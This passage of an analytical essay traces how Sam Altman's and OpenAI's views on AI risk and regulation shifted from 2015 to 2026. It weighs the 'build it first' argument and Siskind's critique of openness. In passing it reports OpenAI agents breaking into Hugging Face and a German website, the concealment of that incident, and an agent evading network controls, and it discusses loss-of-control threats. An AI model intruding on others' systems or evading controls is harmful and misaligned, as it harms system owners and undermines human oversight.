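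Six days later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever extended the idea to the whole world in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that "given the possibility of existential risk", governments couldn't just react to events. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would have to face inspections, audits and limits on deployment. Tracking computing power and electricity could help inspectors find such projects. Altman had left both the treaty and the method of detection out of part 2.

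They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. But they thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. Altman had started from the same belief in his email to Musk of 25 May 2015.

Altman then signed a statement published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reprints the full 22-word statement, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and ranks it with pandemics and nuclear war. No later text with Altman's name on it is closer to his 2015 claim, though "a global priority" is milder than "the greatest threat".

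Signing the statement required little of Altman. Two months earlier, Tallinn had signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, but Altman had declined because it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer pointed out that the shorter statement had even less nuance, but it didn't ask anyone to pause. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, explained that a longer text would have given people details to object to. Other critics, such as the linguist Emily Bender, thought talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing.

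### Brussels and Sacramento

While Altman was asking for regulation in Washington, he also criticized the European Union's AI Act. On 24 May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the act, but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

In June 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken a draft of the EU's AI Act. Some lawmakers wanted to treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would have brought strict duties. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high risk in itself, although people could use it in risky ways. The text that the European Parliament approved that month left the designation out. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced it. OpenAI said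 that policymakers had asked for its views.

This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks, because Altman wanted strict rules only above a high capability threshold, and GPT-3 was far from superhuman. In *Governance of superintelligence*, he and his colleagues wrote openly that developers below the threshold should not be subject to licenses or audits.

OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 in August 2024 is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony. The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, which was the kind of threshold he had recommended. It also required outside audits, as he had recommended, but did not require a license. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. Musk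 supported the bill. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

Kwon's argument has some merit, since the risk of extinction isn't confined to California and fifty sets of state rules would be a nuisance. But Congress had passed nothing in the fifteen months since Altman's testimony, so a company that rejected state law in favor of federal law was in practice choosing no law for the time being.

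### "Disastrous"

Chris Lehane, a political strategist and veteran of the Clinton White House, joined OpenAI in 2024 and became its chief global affairs officer. He had set up a political fund that helped defeat opponents of the cryptocurrency industry, according to Lapowsky in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*. In March 2025, Axios observed in *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* that the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to explaining how to keep growing and beat China. That week, Lehane (2025) opened OpenAI's proposals to the White House with a line from President Trump's executive order about America's global dominance.

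Altman reversed himself in the same way when he returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Asked about requiring companies to get government approval before they release powerful models, he said it would be "disastrous" for the American lead. He wanted a single federal framework with a "light touch". Two years earlier, the first item on his list had been an agency with the power to refuse a license. A license might cover a company rather than each model, but the two proposals were still similar, because he had told Kennedy that the agency would license efforts according to what they could do.

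His view of the danger was milder too. In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described people mostly getting used to wonders. He said developers still had to solve the alignment problem, meaning how to get AI to pursue what people really want over the long term. He did not mention extinction or propose a law.

On 12 August, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI (2025) published a letter asking Governor Newsom to have the state treat developers as complying with its law if they had signed either a safety agreement with a federal agency or the European Union's voluntary code of practice. OpenAI had just signed both, so the exemption would have covered it immediately. The company argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation without improving safety, that small companies could not afford to comply, and that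 Chinese companies would ignore the rules and profit from them.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigned for SB 53, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill and using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to go after critics. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) recounts the accusation and adds that OpenAI implied Musk was secretly funding Encode. Kwon said that Encode had intervened in the lawsuit on Musk's side, so it was fair to ask who funded the group.

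Personal political donations may be the strongest evidence of what people at OpenAI wanted. Brockman became the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, and Goldman describes Lehane as a force behind it. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but he was OpenAI's president and co-wrote the proposal for international inspectors.

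### Half a return

Altman began to return to his earlier language in 2026. At a summit in India in February he called for "something like the IAEA", as he had in 2023. Within hours Lehane gave a milder version in an interview with Hindustan Times, *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*. He described a "nascent" network of national institutes that test models and might gradually agree on standards. These institutes only advise, whereas the IAEA inspects sites under binding treaties.

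In April OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper with ideas ranging from public wealth funds to a shorter working week. Altman compared them with the New Deal. The paper is mainly about economics, but according to an article reposted on europe.pub, OpenAI also promised to watch for extreme cases, including AI systems evading human control. This adds some detail to the last proposal in Altman's 2015 list, a framework for long-term coexistence with SMI, which he had left almost blank.

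Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment replied that changes this large would not happen on their own, and that the paper amounted to public relations "to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He wanted the industry to spend its lobbying money on the ideas. Lucia Velasco, who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, thought the paper useful but noted that OpenAI was proposing the limits it would work under. Calvin liked the suggestions on audits and incident reporting, and hoped OpenAI's allies would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

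Later that month, Altman (2026) discussed the dangers in *Our principles* under the heading "Resilience". He gave new pathogens and cyberattacks as examples and did not mention extinction. He wrote that OpenAI's fear of releasing GPT-2, its 2019 language model, had been misplaced. But he also expected periods when developers would have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which is closer to a promise to stop than anything in the 2015 essays.

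OpenAI released its federal plan on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems and proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate the most capable models before their release. According to longform.social, the plan would not let the government approve or block a release. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a plague, it could warn people, but the company could still release the model. The plan is roughly Altman's 2015 proposal for a demonstration to the regulator, and it leaves out the license he proposed in 2023.

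The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the plan relied on the term "severe risk" without defining it, and that there was no agreed way to measure self-improvement or loss of control. OpenAI wanted CAISI to work out the measurements later with the companies it would be measuring. The institute warned that such gaps can last, citing a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents that still had no settled definition of the incidents it covered four years later. Altman's undefined "checkpoint" had the same weakness. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought OpenAI was still not frank about the full scope of the problem, but that the plan was much better than he had expected.

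Lehane was meanwhile changing his approach to the states. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), he called the new approach "reverse federalism", meaning that if Congress did nothing, similar laws in several states could become a national standard. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that mandated outside audits, a requirement it had fought in California two years before.

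### September 2026

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 9 September, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules on the most capable models before it adjourned in December, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wanted common tests, independent assessment, security requirements and incident reports. He also asked governments to set shared standards for when development "should slow or stop". Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* treated this as a reversal.

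OpenAI's request to Congress reversed the 2025 position more clearly than it restored the 2023 one. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) refers to "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which sounds like a power to refuse deployment. But Lehane referred readers to the June plan for details, and that plan doesn't give the government this power. He also didn't name anyone who could order a company to stop.

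He also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of them before. According to NDTV, it had lobbied against some of them. He said the company had reconsidered after "the recent jump in capabilities". By then the legislature had already passed all four. Newsom signed two of them that same day, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, so OpenAI can have had little influence on whether they became law.

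OpenAI's own record on reporting incidents was poor that week. Reuters had found that the company's agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board for other agents, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Lehane's proposal would require companies to promptly notify the owner of any system their models break into. This is a real concession, because it would bind OpenAI in the kind of case it had kept quiet about.

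Some critics close to the White House thought the companies wanted rules that would protect their dominance by raising costs for smaller rivals. Lehane answered that the rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. In mid-September, Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, described Brockman's political committee as still paying to override state AI laws while Lehane praised regulation through the states.

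On 12 September Dario Amodei, who had read drafts of the 2015 essays and now ran Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* quotes Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman also promised to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators access to its systems. He had already suggested an agreed limit on the speed of progress in May 2023, so his agreement with Amodei was not a concession.

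This time the company also acted, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models later in September after one of its agents evaded network controls. Brockman said the company had halted a quarter of its production engineering projects during the security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

### A limit on intelligence itself

Altman's most far-reaching proposal came on 30 November 2026, when he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. He summarized it on X: "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people." The limits could rise as safety measures improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold.

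In Altman's 2015 essays, the danger came from a machine with the wrong goal, or with no concern for people. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports that OpenAI later argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. TechRadar's *We can't get it back* describes a podcast interview in which Altman feared that people might hand over control "intentionally or accidentally" and be unable to recover it. His other great fear was that one person, company or country would become far too powerful.

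Altman said, "I don't want to be a Labrador." The comparison suggests that people could lose control but stay alive and be well looked after, as Labradors usually are. A permanent loss of control would still be an existential catastrophe, so he was again describing an existential risk without predicting extinction. His view had also changed greatly since his remarks in part 1 about evolution replacing humans.

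To measure the thresholds, OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

Suppose a model gave four words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

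OpenAI calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It takes little compute and is hard to dispute, but it is a strange way to compare machines with people. Researchers at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, found in 2022 that people predict the next word worse than even small language models do, so machines passed us on this measure years ago. Laboratories would also have to test on the same text and make sure no model had seen it in training, since a model that had memorized it would score very well.

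In a one-paragraph commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is about right if the developers themselves decide when a limit can rise, but too harsh if someone else does. Altman conceded that it was "a high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot.

OpenAI also wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. Altman had thought in 2015 that it was almost certain nobody could stop AI, and in 2023 he thought trying would be risky. The pledge was consistent with these views, because one company's promise doesn't stop the others. He therefore wanted shared standards, so that careful companies would not fall behind.

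| Date | Setting | On the danger | On regulation | Compared with 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Airbnb conference | "The end of the world" | $100 billion for safety research | Repeats it, more strongly |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate | "Can go quite wrong" | A new agency with power to license | Softens the danger, extends regulation |
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI post | "Possibility of existential risk" | International inspections | Repeats the danger, extends regulation |
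| 30 May 2023 | Joint statement | Extinction | None | Repeats the danger, slightly softened |
| May 2025 | Senate | Little | Prior approval "disastrous" | Reverses the 2023 proposal, softens the call of 2015 |
| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Alignment still to solve | None | Softens it |
| April 2026 | *Our principles* | Pathogens, cyberattacks, alignment | Work with governments before proceeding | Softens the danger, extends the remedy |
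| June 2026 | OpenAI's federal plan | Early self-improvement | Tests before release, no power to block | Repeats the first proposal |
| September 2026 | OpenAI post and Altman's reply to Amodei | Self-improvement | Mandatory rules, "pace the frontier" | Repeats the call for regulation |
| November 2026 | OpenAI post | Loss of control | Limits relative to people | Extends it |

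## Whether founding OpenAI fits the warning

In February 2015 Altman warned that superhuman machine intelligence might wipe out humanity, and in December he co-founded OpenAI, whose work he expected to surpass human intelligence. Some people call that hypocrisy, while others think a man who fears a technology has good reason to want it in careful hands. They are often arguing about different things. Altman's sincerity depends on what he believed, and his consistency depends on whether his plan for a laboratory agreed with his essays. Even if he was both sincere and consistent, his argument for building the laboratory could still be wrong, because the laboratory might increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

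Anyone can test the argument without knowing what Altman privately believed, so it is the best place to start.

### The "build it first" argument in steps

Altman's email to Musk of 25 May 2015 gives the argument in three sentences. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Nobody can stop the development of advanced AI.
2. It matters greatly who develops it first.
3. Our group would be safer than the group most likely to win without us.
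4. Our entry will not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

| Premise | In the essays | Elsewhere in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop it | Partly: SMI will very likely come at some point | Email of 25 May: "almost definitely not" |
| Who is first matters | Nearly: what happens with the first SMI is "very important" | Email of 25 May: better if "someone other than Google" is first |
| Our group would be safer | No | Implied on 25 May; the June plan makes safety "a first-class requirement" |
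| Our entry won't speed up the race too much | No | No known document argues for it |

In part 2, Altman wrote about what happens with the first SMI, which isn't quite the same as who builds it. But he also wanted regulation to "speed up the good guys", so he already thought some developers were better than others, though he had not yet claimed that he would be one of the better ones.

Brockman came closest to addressing the danger of a race. In November, he told Musk that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. He added that this approach was the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution. He gave no reason to expect Google to see OpenAI as neutral.

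A little algebra shows how the premises depend on one another. Suppose Google will win if nobody else enters, and the chance of catastrophe is then *g*. A new laboratory has a chance *w* of winning instead, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is *n*. Its entry also makes everyone hurry, which adds *h* to the risk whoever wins. The risk with the new laboratory is

*w* × *n* + (1 − *w*) × *g* + *h*,

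which is lower than *g* only if

*w* × (*g* − *n*) > *h*.

The figures in this table are invented.

| Chance that the new laboratory wins | Risk if Google wins | Risk if the new laboratory wins | Most that haste can add before entry does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 0.5 points |
| 30% | 20% | 15% | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 20% | 5% | 4.5 points |
| 60% | 20% | 5% | 9 points |

Fear of Google therefore doesn't justify founding a new laboratory unless that laboratory would be much safer than Google and have a good chance of beating it. It can usually improve that chance only by working faster, which increases *h*. The algebra leaves out one benefit, since a laboratory that never wins may still produce safety research that the winner uses.

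### Whether the premises hold

Altman was probably right that he couldn't stop AI, and no company could have done so alone. But people can slow a technology down or regulate it without stopping it, as he had asked governments to do less than three months earlier. If SMI is coming anyway, that is a reason to prepare for it, but building it needs a further reason.

In 2023 OpenAI went further and claimed that trying to stop superintelligence would itself be risky. A reader in the online discussion *[Linkpost] “Governance of superintelligence” by OpenAI* complained that the company hadn't explained why, and suggested a reason. If AI research paused for five years while factories kept making chips, the first group to resume could immediately use far more hardware, and progress might be very sudden. Altman seems to have held a similar view. One commenter on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview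 touching on AI safety* was surprised to hear him say that it would be safer for AI to arrive sooner rather than later. This reasoning assumes that the supply of chips would grow whatever the laboratories do. But the laboratories buy the chips, and OpenAI has since announced a $500 billion project to build data centers, so its own work increases the number of chips being made.

The claim that nobody can stop AI also becomes truer as more people act on it, because each new company gives the next founder one more rival he cannot stop. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), told Arjomand in *A Conversation with Karen Hao* that almost every senior leader of OpenAI had left to form a competitor. Her examples include Anthropic, Musk's xAI and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence.

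Who builds SMI first matters most if one machine pulls far ahead of the rest, because its owner might gain enormous power. It matters much less if many similar machines arrive within a few months of one another. If nobody knows how to control SMI, the owner's good intentions won't help, because the indifferent machine in part 1 would kill everyone whether Google or Altman had built it. To reduce that danger, the winner has to be better at making a machine safe, but Altman says nothing in his email to Musk about Google being careless.

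In 2015 there was little evidence that OpenAI would be a safer developer of AI than DeepMind. Hassabis had attended the Puerto Rico conference on AI safety, which DeepMind had helped organize. A few weeks after OpenAI launched, he warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger, in an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces. But OpenAI had a nonprofit's freedom from shareholders and a plan for its board to approve dangerous releases. Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind, later thought OpenAI was better placed because people there had cared about safety from the start.

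The founders soon had doubts about one another. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Altman admitted at the time that he had lost a lot of trust with them. In November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within days. The directors had not accused him of releasing anything dangerous. But his June 2015 plan relied on a board that could overrule whoever ran the laboratory, and this board could not enforce its decision.

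The weakest premise, which Altman never discussed, is that a new laboratory would not make its rivals hurry. A new laboratory gives them a reason to hurry because it competes with them for researchers, attention and money. OpenAI competed this way from the start. It raised its founding team's salaries the day after the launch because Altman expected counteroffers from DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk asked his colleagues for "a high sense of urgency" in an email that OpenAI later published. He wanted a significant result within six to nine months so that talented people would take notice. Brockman was then trying to hire Ian Goodfellow, who earned about $765,000 a year at Google, mostly in stock, and Brockman expected Google to fight to keep him.

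Hiring a researcher away from Google doesn't by itself speed up AI, and it might even slow Google down. But higher pay draws more people into the field, and a leader with a rival close behind has less time to be careful. If Google were three years ahead of everyone else and needed two years to test its system properly, it could do the tests and still finish first. If a new laboratory cut that lead to one year, Google would lose the race unless it skipped some of the tests.

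The usual answer is that Google would have led regardless. It owned DeepMind, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI's founders thought they were behind. Internal Tech Emails lists a December 2018 message in which Musk wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands, and an October 2020 message in which Altman wrote that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars.

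That is a good answer to anyone who thinks there would be no powerful AI if Altman had stayed at Y Combinator, but it doesn't show that powerful AI would have come as soon. Google had the transformer for five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, then announced a rival chatbot about ten weeks later. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Someone else might have pushed Google to compete a year or two later, and nobody can say how much that time would have been worth. But OpenAI clearly sped up the race, so anyone who defends the argument has to show that the benefits of founding it outweigh the lost time.

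### Siskind's objection to openness

The best-known early criticism of the new laboratory is Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, which Scott Siskind published under his pen name, Scott Alexander, on 17 December 2015, six days after the launch. It begins with an invented history. Around 1920, some elites fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. They find a way to build one from the parts of a Model T engine and send the instructions to every household, so that nobody can have a monopoly. But a bomb built slightly wrong destroys the whole hemisphere, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

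Altman and Musk had been asked at the launch what would happen if "Dr. Evil" used their AI. Siskind thought this was the wrong worry, because it would be unexpectedly good news if anyone could control the first superintelligence. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins unless Dr. Good has a head start, which Dr. Good would lose by publishing everything he learns.

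This objection depends on two conditions. The first is a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from weak AI to superhuman AI. Siskind points out that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but that people got from spears to nuclear weapons in a few tens of thousands. This isn't good evidence that a small increase in intelligence produces a huge increase in power, because people with spears had much the same brains as people with nuclear weapons, and the progress between them came mostly from accumulating knowledge.

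The other condition is that advanced AI is hard to control. Siskind writes that Google Maps still sometimes directs people over a cliff, despite years of work and tens of millions of users. Google then fixes the program, but a machine more powerful than its makers might not let them fix it. Tests on a machine as clever as a cow might also reveal little about how a superhuman one would behave. Dr. Good would need a lot of time for testing, and openness would take that time away.

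Siskind then questions whether openness is needed to keep one company from becoming too powerful. If AI develops slowly, he argues, a government can break the company up. If AI develops so fast that the company could defeat the US military before anyone reacted, that is a hard takeoff, when publishing the research is most dangerous. He thinks the benefit of openness is too small to justify the risk in either case. He could tolerate Google taking over the world, because that doesn't "weigh on the same scale" as the probable destruction of the human race.

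He leaves out a case in between, where a company gains power gradually and has captured the government by the time anyone wants to break the company up. He also worries too little about Google. A dictatorship that lasted forever could also be an existential catastrophe, but that is a better reason to fear one company having all the power than to give everyone the plans.

The founders responded to the essay in private. When Musk forwarded it to his colleagues in January 2016, Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a similar answer that Brockman prepared for a magazine's fact checker in March. He wrote that OpenAI would give away its research for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He still expected many AI systems of about equal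 ability to keep any one bad actor in check, though he didn't claim to have all the answers.

So the founders accepted much of Siskind's point about openness, but their reply does nothing about the race and creates another problem. OpenAI was supposed to prevent a concentration of power. If it stops sharing its work just as that work becomes powerful, OpenAI will hold that concentrated power itself. Sutskever answered that everyone would still benefit from the results, but that requires people to trust whoever distributes them.

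Siskind did not accuse the founders of bad faith. People in the field had told him that competition was intensifying, and he thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation", in which Dr. Good tried something risky because he could no longer both keep up and be careful. In 2023 he wrote on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a race was the one thing everyone had been trying to avoid in the early 2010s.

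### Whether Altman was carrying out his own program

On the most favorable account, Altman did what he had asked governments to do. He had called for immediate safety research, a lot of funding for careful groups, and help for "the good guys". No government responded, so he raised private money and gathered researchers himself, including Amodei, who had read drafts of the essays.

If this is right, the plans for the laboratory should resemble part 2, and in places they do. On 25 May Altman promised to support all regulation. In June he made safety a first-class requirement, and in November he wanted to require board approval for dangerous releases. OpenAI's researchers later did important work on safety.

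But the plans depart from the strictest proposals in part 2. In March Altman wanted regulators to regularly examine what developers could do, yet none of the plans for the laboratory included an outside inspector. He had also wanted the first SMI to have no effect on the world beyond detecting others. His later plans were incompatible with that limit. By June he wanted to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and at the launch he expected OpenAI's technology to surpass human intelligence and be available to everyone.

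In part 2, Altman supported funding only for groups that complied with his proposed rules. When OpenAI launched, those rules didn't exist, and he had put off publishing his letter asking for them. Founding the laboratory therefore fit his wish to help careful developers, but not the restrictions he wanted to place on them. He never compared the two plans in the documents, so they don't show whether he noticed the difference.

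### Whether he changed his mind about slowing AI down

Perhaps Altman hoped in March that laws would slow down the bad guys and had given up by May. He began his email of 25 May by saying he had been "thinking a lot" about whether anyone could stop AI. He had apparently found it hard to get signatures for his letter to the government. HackerNoon's *Musk* (2024), a reprint of part of Musk's complaint, adds that Musk approached President Obama in 2015 and that regulation never came. Years later, a reader of *[Linkpost] Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence* also guessed that Altman changed his strategy because nobody had passed the rules he wanted.

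If Altman had given up hope of stopping AI, there should be some trace of the change, such as a message from April complaining that officials won't listen, but none has come out. His conclusion in May wasn't new either. He had already written in *The Software Revolution*, published before either essay, that nobody could stop technological progress and that well-meaning people should stay ahead. He had never expressed a hope of stopping AI, and Part 2 asked governments to regulate SMI, not prevent it.

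A smaller change in Altman's views fits the evidence better. He still believed that AI was coming, but he either lost confidence that governments would act in time or became more confident that he could do something himself. This explanation rests mainly on an email to Elon Musk, whose support he wanted, so the reason Altman gave may not have been his real one.

### Whether the warning was a means to an end

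Musk's lawyers made the strongest accusation, writing that Altman and Brockman "intentionally courted and deceived" Musk by preying on his fear of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Accuses Sam Altman of Mishandling OpenAI in New Suit* (2024). Legaltech Monitor's *Elon Musk Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman on Fraud and Breach of Contract* (2024) summarizes the claim as "feigning shared concerns" about the danger. According to the complaint, Musk had been holding dinners about how to counter Google since it bought DeepMind, and in 2015 he thought Altman understood him.

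If Altman was pretending, there might be a plan for the laboratory from before the essays, or a private message in which he laughed at the danger. Nobody has published either, although Musk's lawyers had good reason to look and could demand documents in a court case. Dataconomy had reported on part 2 by 6 March, and the first dated plan for the laboratory is the email of 25 May, eleven weeks later. Brockman recalled that Altman was already thinking about a laboratory some weeks before that email, but not before part 2. Altman had also asked for regulation of AI before he is known to have discussed it with Musk.

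The lack of evidence makes a planned deception less likely but doesn't rule it out. Altman might have had the idea in February and told nobody, or mentioned it only in conversation.

There is much better evidence that the warning was useful to Altman. It gave him something in common with Musk, who brought money to the laboratory. *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk also drew talented people there, as Altman later acknowledged. On launch day Altman told Musk that the recruits were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

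But OpenAI's appeal to researchers went beyond fear. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years, Elon Musk and AI* (2025), Altman recalled that the pitch was "just come build AGI". He said the idea was so heretical that it put off 99 percent of people and left the original thinkers. He was recalling this ten years later, while running a company that sells AI. But his account makes sense, because many AI researchers in 2015 thought talk of extinction was silly, and a founder who only wanted to hire them would have done better to leave it out.

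Hao's account differs from Musk's. She said in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* that Altman chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission because he was late, couldn't match Google's money, and needed another way to attract recruits and goodwill. She quoted a 2013 blog post in which he repeated the saying that the most successful people build religions, and added that the best way to build a religion seemed to be to build a company. She described the founding to Arjomand as an "egotistical project" by men upset that Google was shaping AI and they were not.

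But Hao's argument doesn't require Altman to have lied, since he could have believed in the danger and also seen that talking about it would help him. She thinks leaders like him persuade themselves that they are doing the best thing for the world, because nobody could run such a company for long while believing otherwise. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography *The Optimist* portrays him as an exceptional dealmaker and fundraiser with a real faith in technology, which is compatible with Hao's view.

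If the founders were driven by ambition, we would expect them to be unable to accept anyone else being in charge, and the events of 2017 and 2018 seem to fit. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk wanted majority ownership, control of the board and the job of chief executive. When he left, he said there had to be a serious competitor to Google and that he would build one himself. But his motives are hard to infer from this, because the "build it first" argument would lead to the same behavior. Someone who sincerely thinks the wrong owner of AI would be a disaster, and trusts himself more than others, will also insist on control.

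### Whether the call for regulation was meant to protect OpenAI

In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI policy, criticized Altman's 2023 proposals, not his 2015 essays. She argued that OpenAI was asking governments to help it corner the market. In her view, the company would accept a heavy regulatory burden because it was already ahead, and the same burden would hurt anyone trying to catch up. She called this an attempt to dig a "moat" around very big technology companies.

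A fixed regulatory cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If licenses and audits cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $1 billion spends 1 percent of its revenue on them, while a rival with $50 million spends 20 percent. OpenAI had proposed to exempt developers below a high threshold of capability, but that would not help a rival close enough to OpenAI in capability to threaten it.

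Bryson also objected to the exemption itself, which she took to mean that smaller developers would not have to document their work, employ qualified staff or submit to audits. She reads too much into it, because OpenAI asked for those developers to be free of "the kind of regulation we describe here", and that phrase does not exempt them from ordinary product laws.

The theory fails for 2015 because Altman had no AI company to protect when he wrote part 2. He ran a firm that invested in startups, the companies that fixed costs hurt most. Even if he was secretly planning a laboratory, it would have been a newcomer, and strict rules would have protected Google from it.

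Bryson's essay charges that OpenAI wanted a moat and, in its title, that the company didn't want to be regulated at all. These charges lead to different predictions about OpenAI's conduct in later years. A company that wanted a moat should have welcomed California's SB 1047, which would have burdened only the biggest developers. OpenAI opposed the bill, which counts against the first charge but fits the second. Even if either charge is true, the rules OpenAI proposed in 2023 could have been good ones, because a license that suits the leading company might still stop a dangerous machine.
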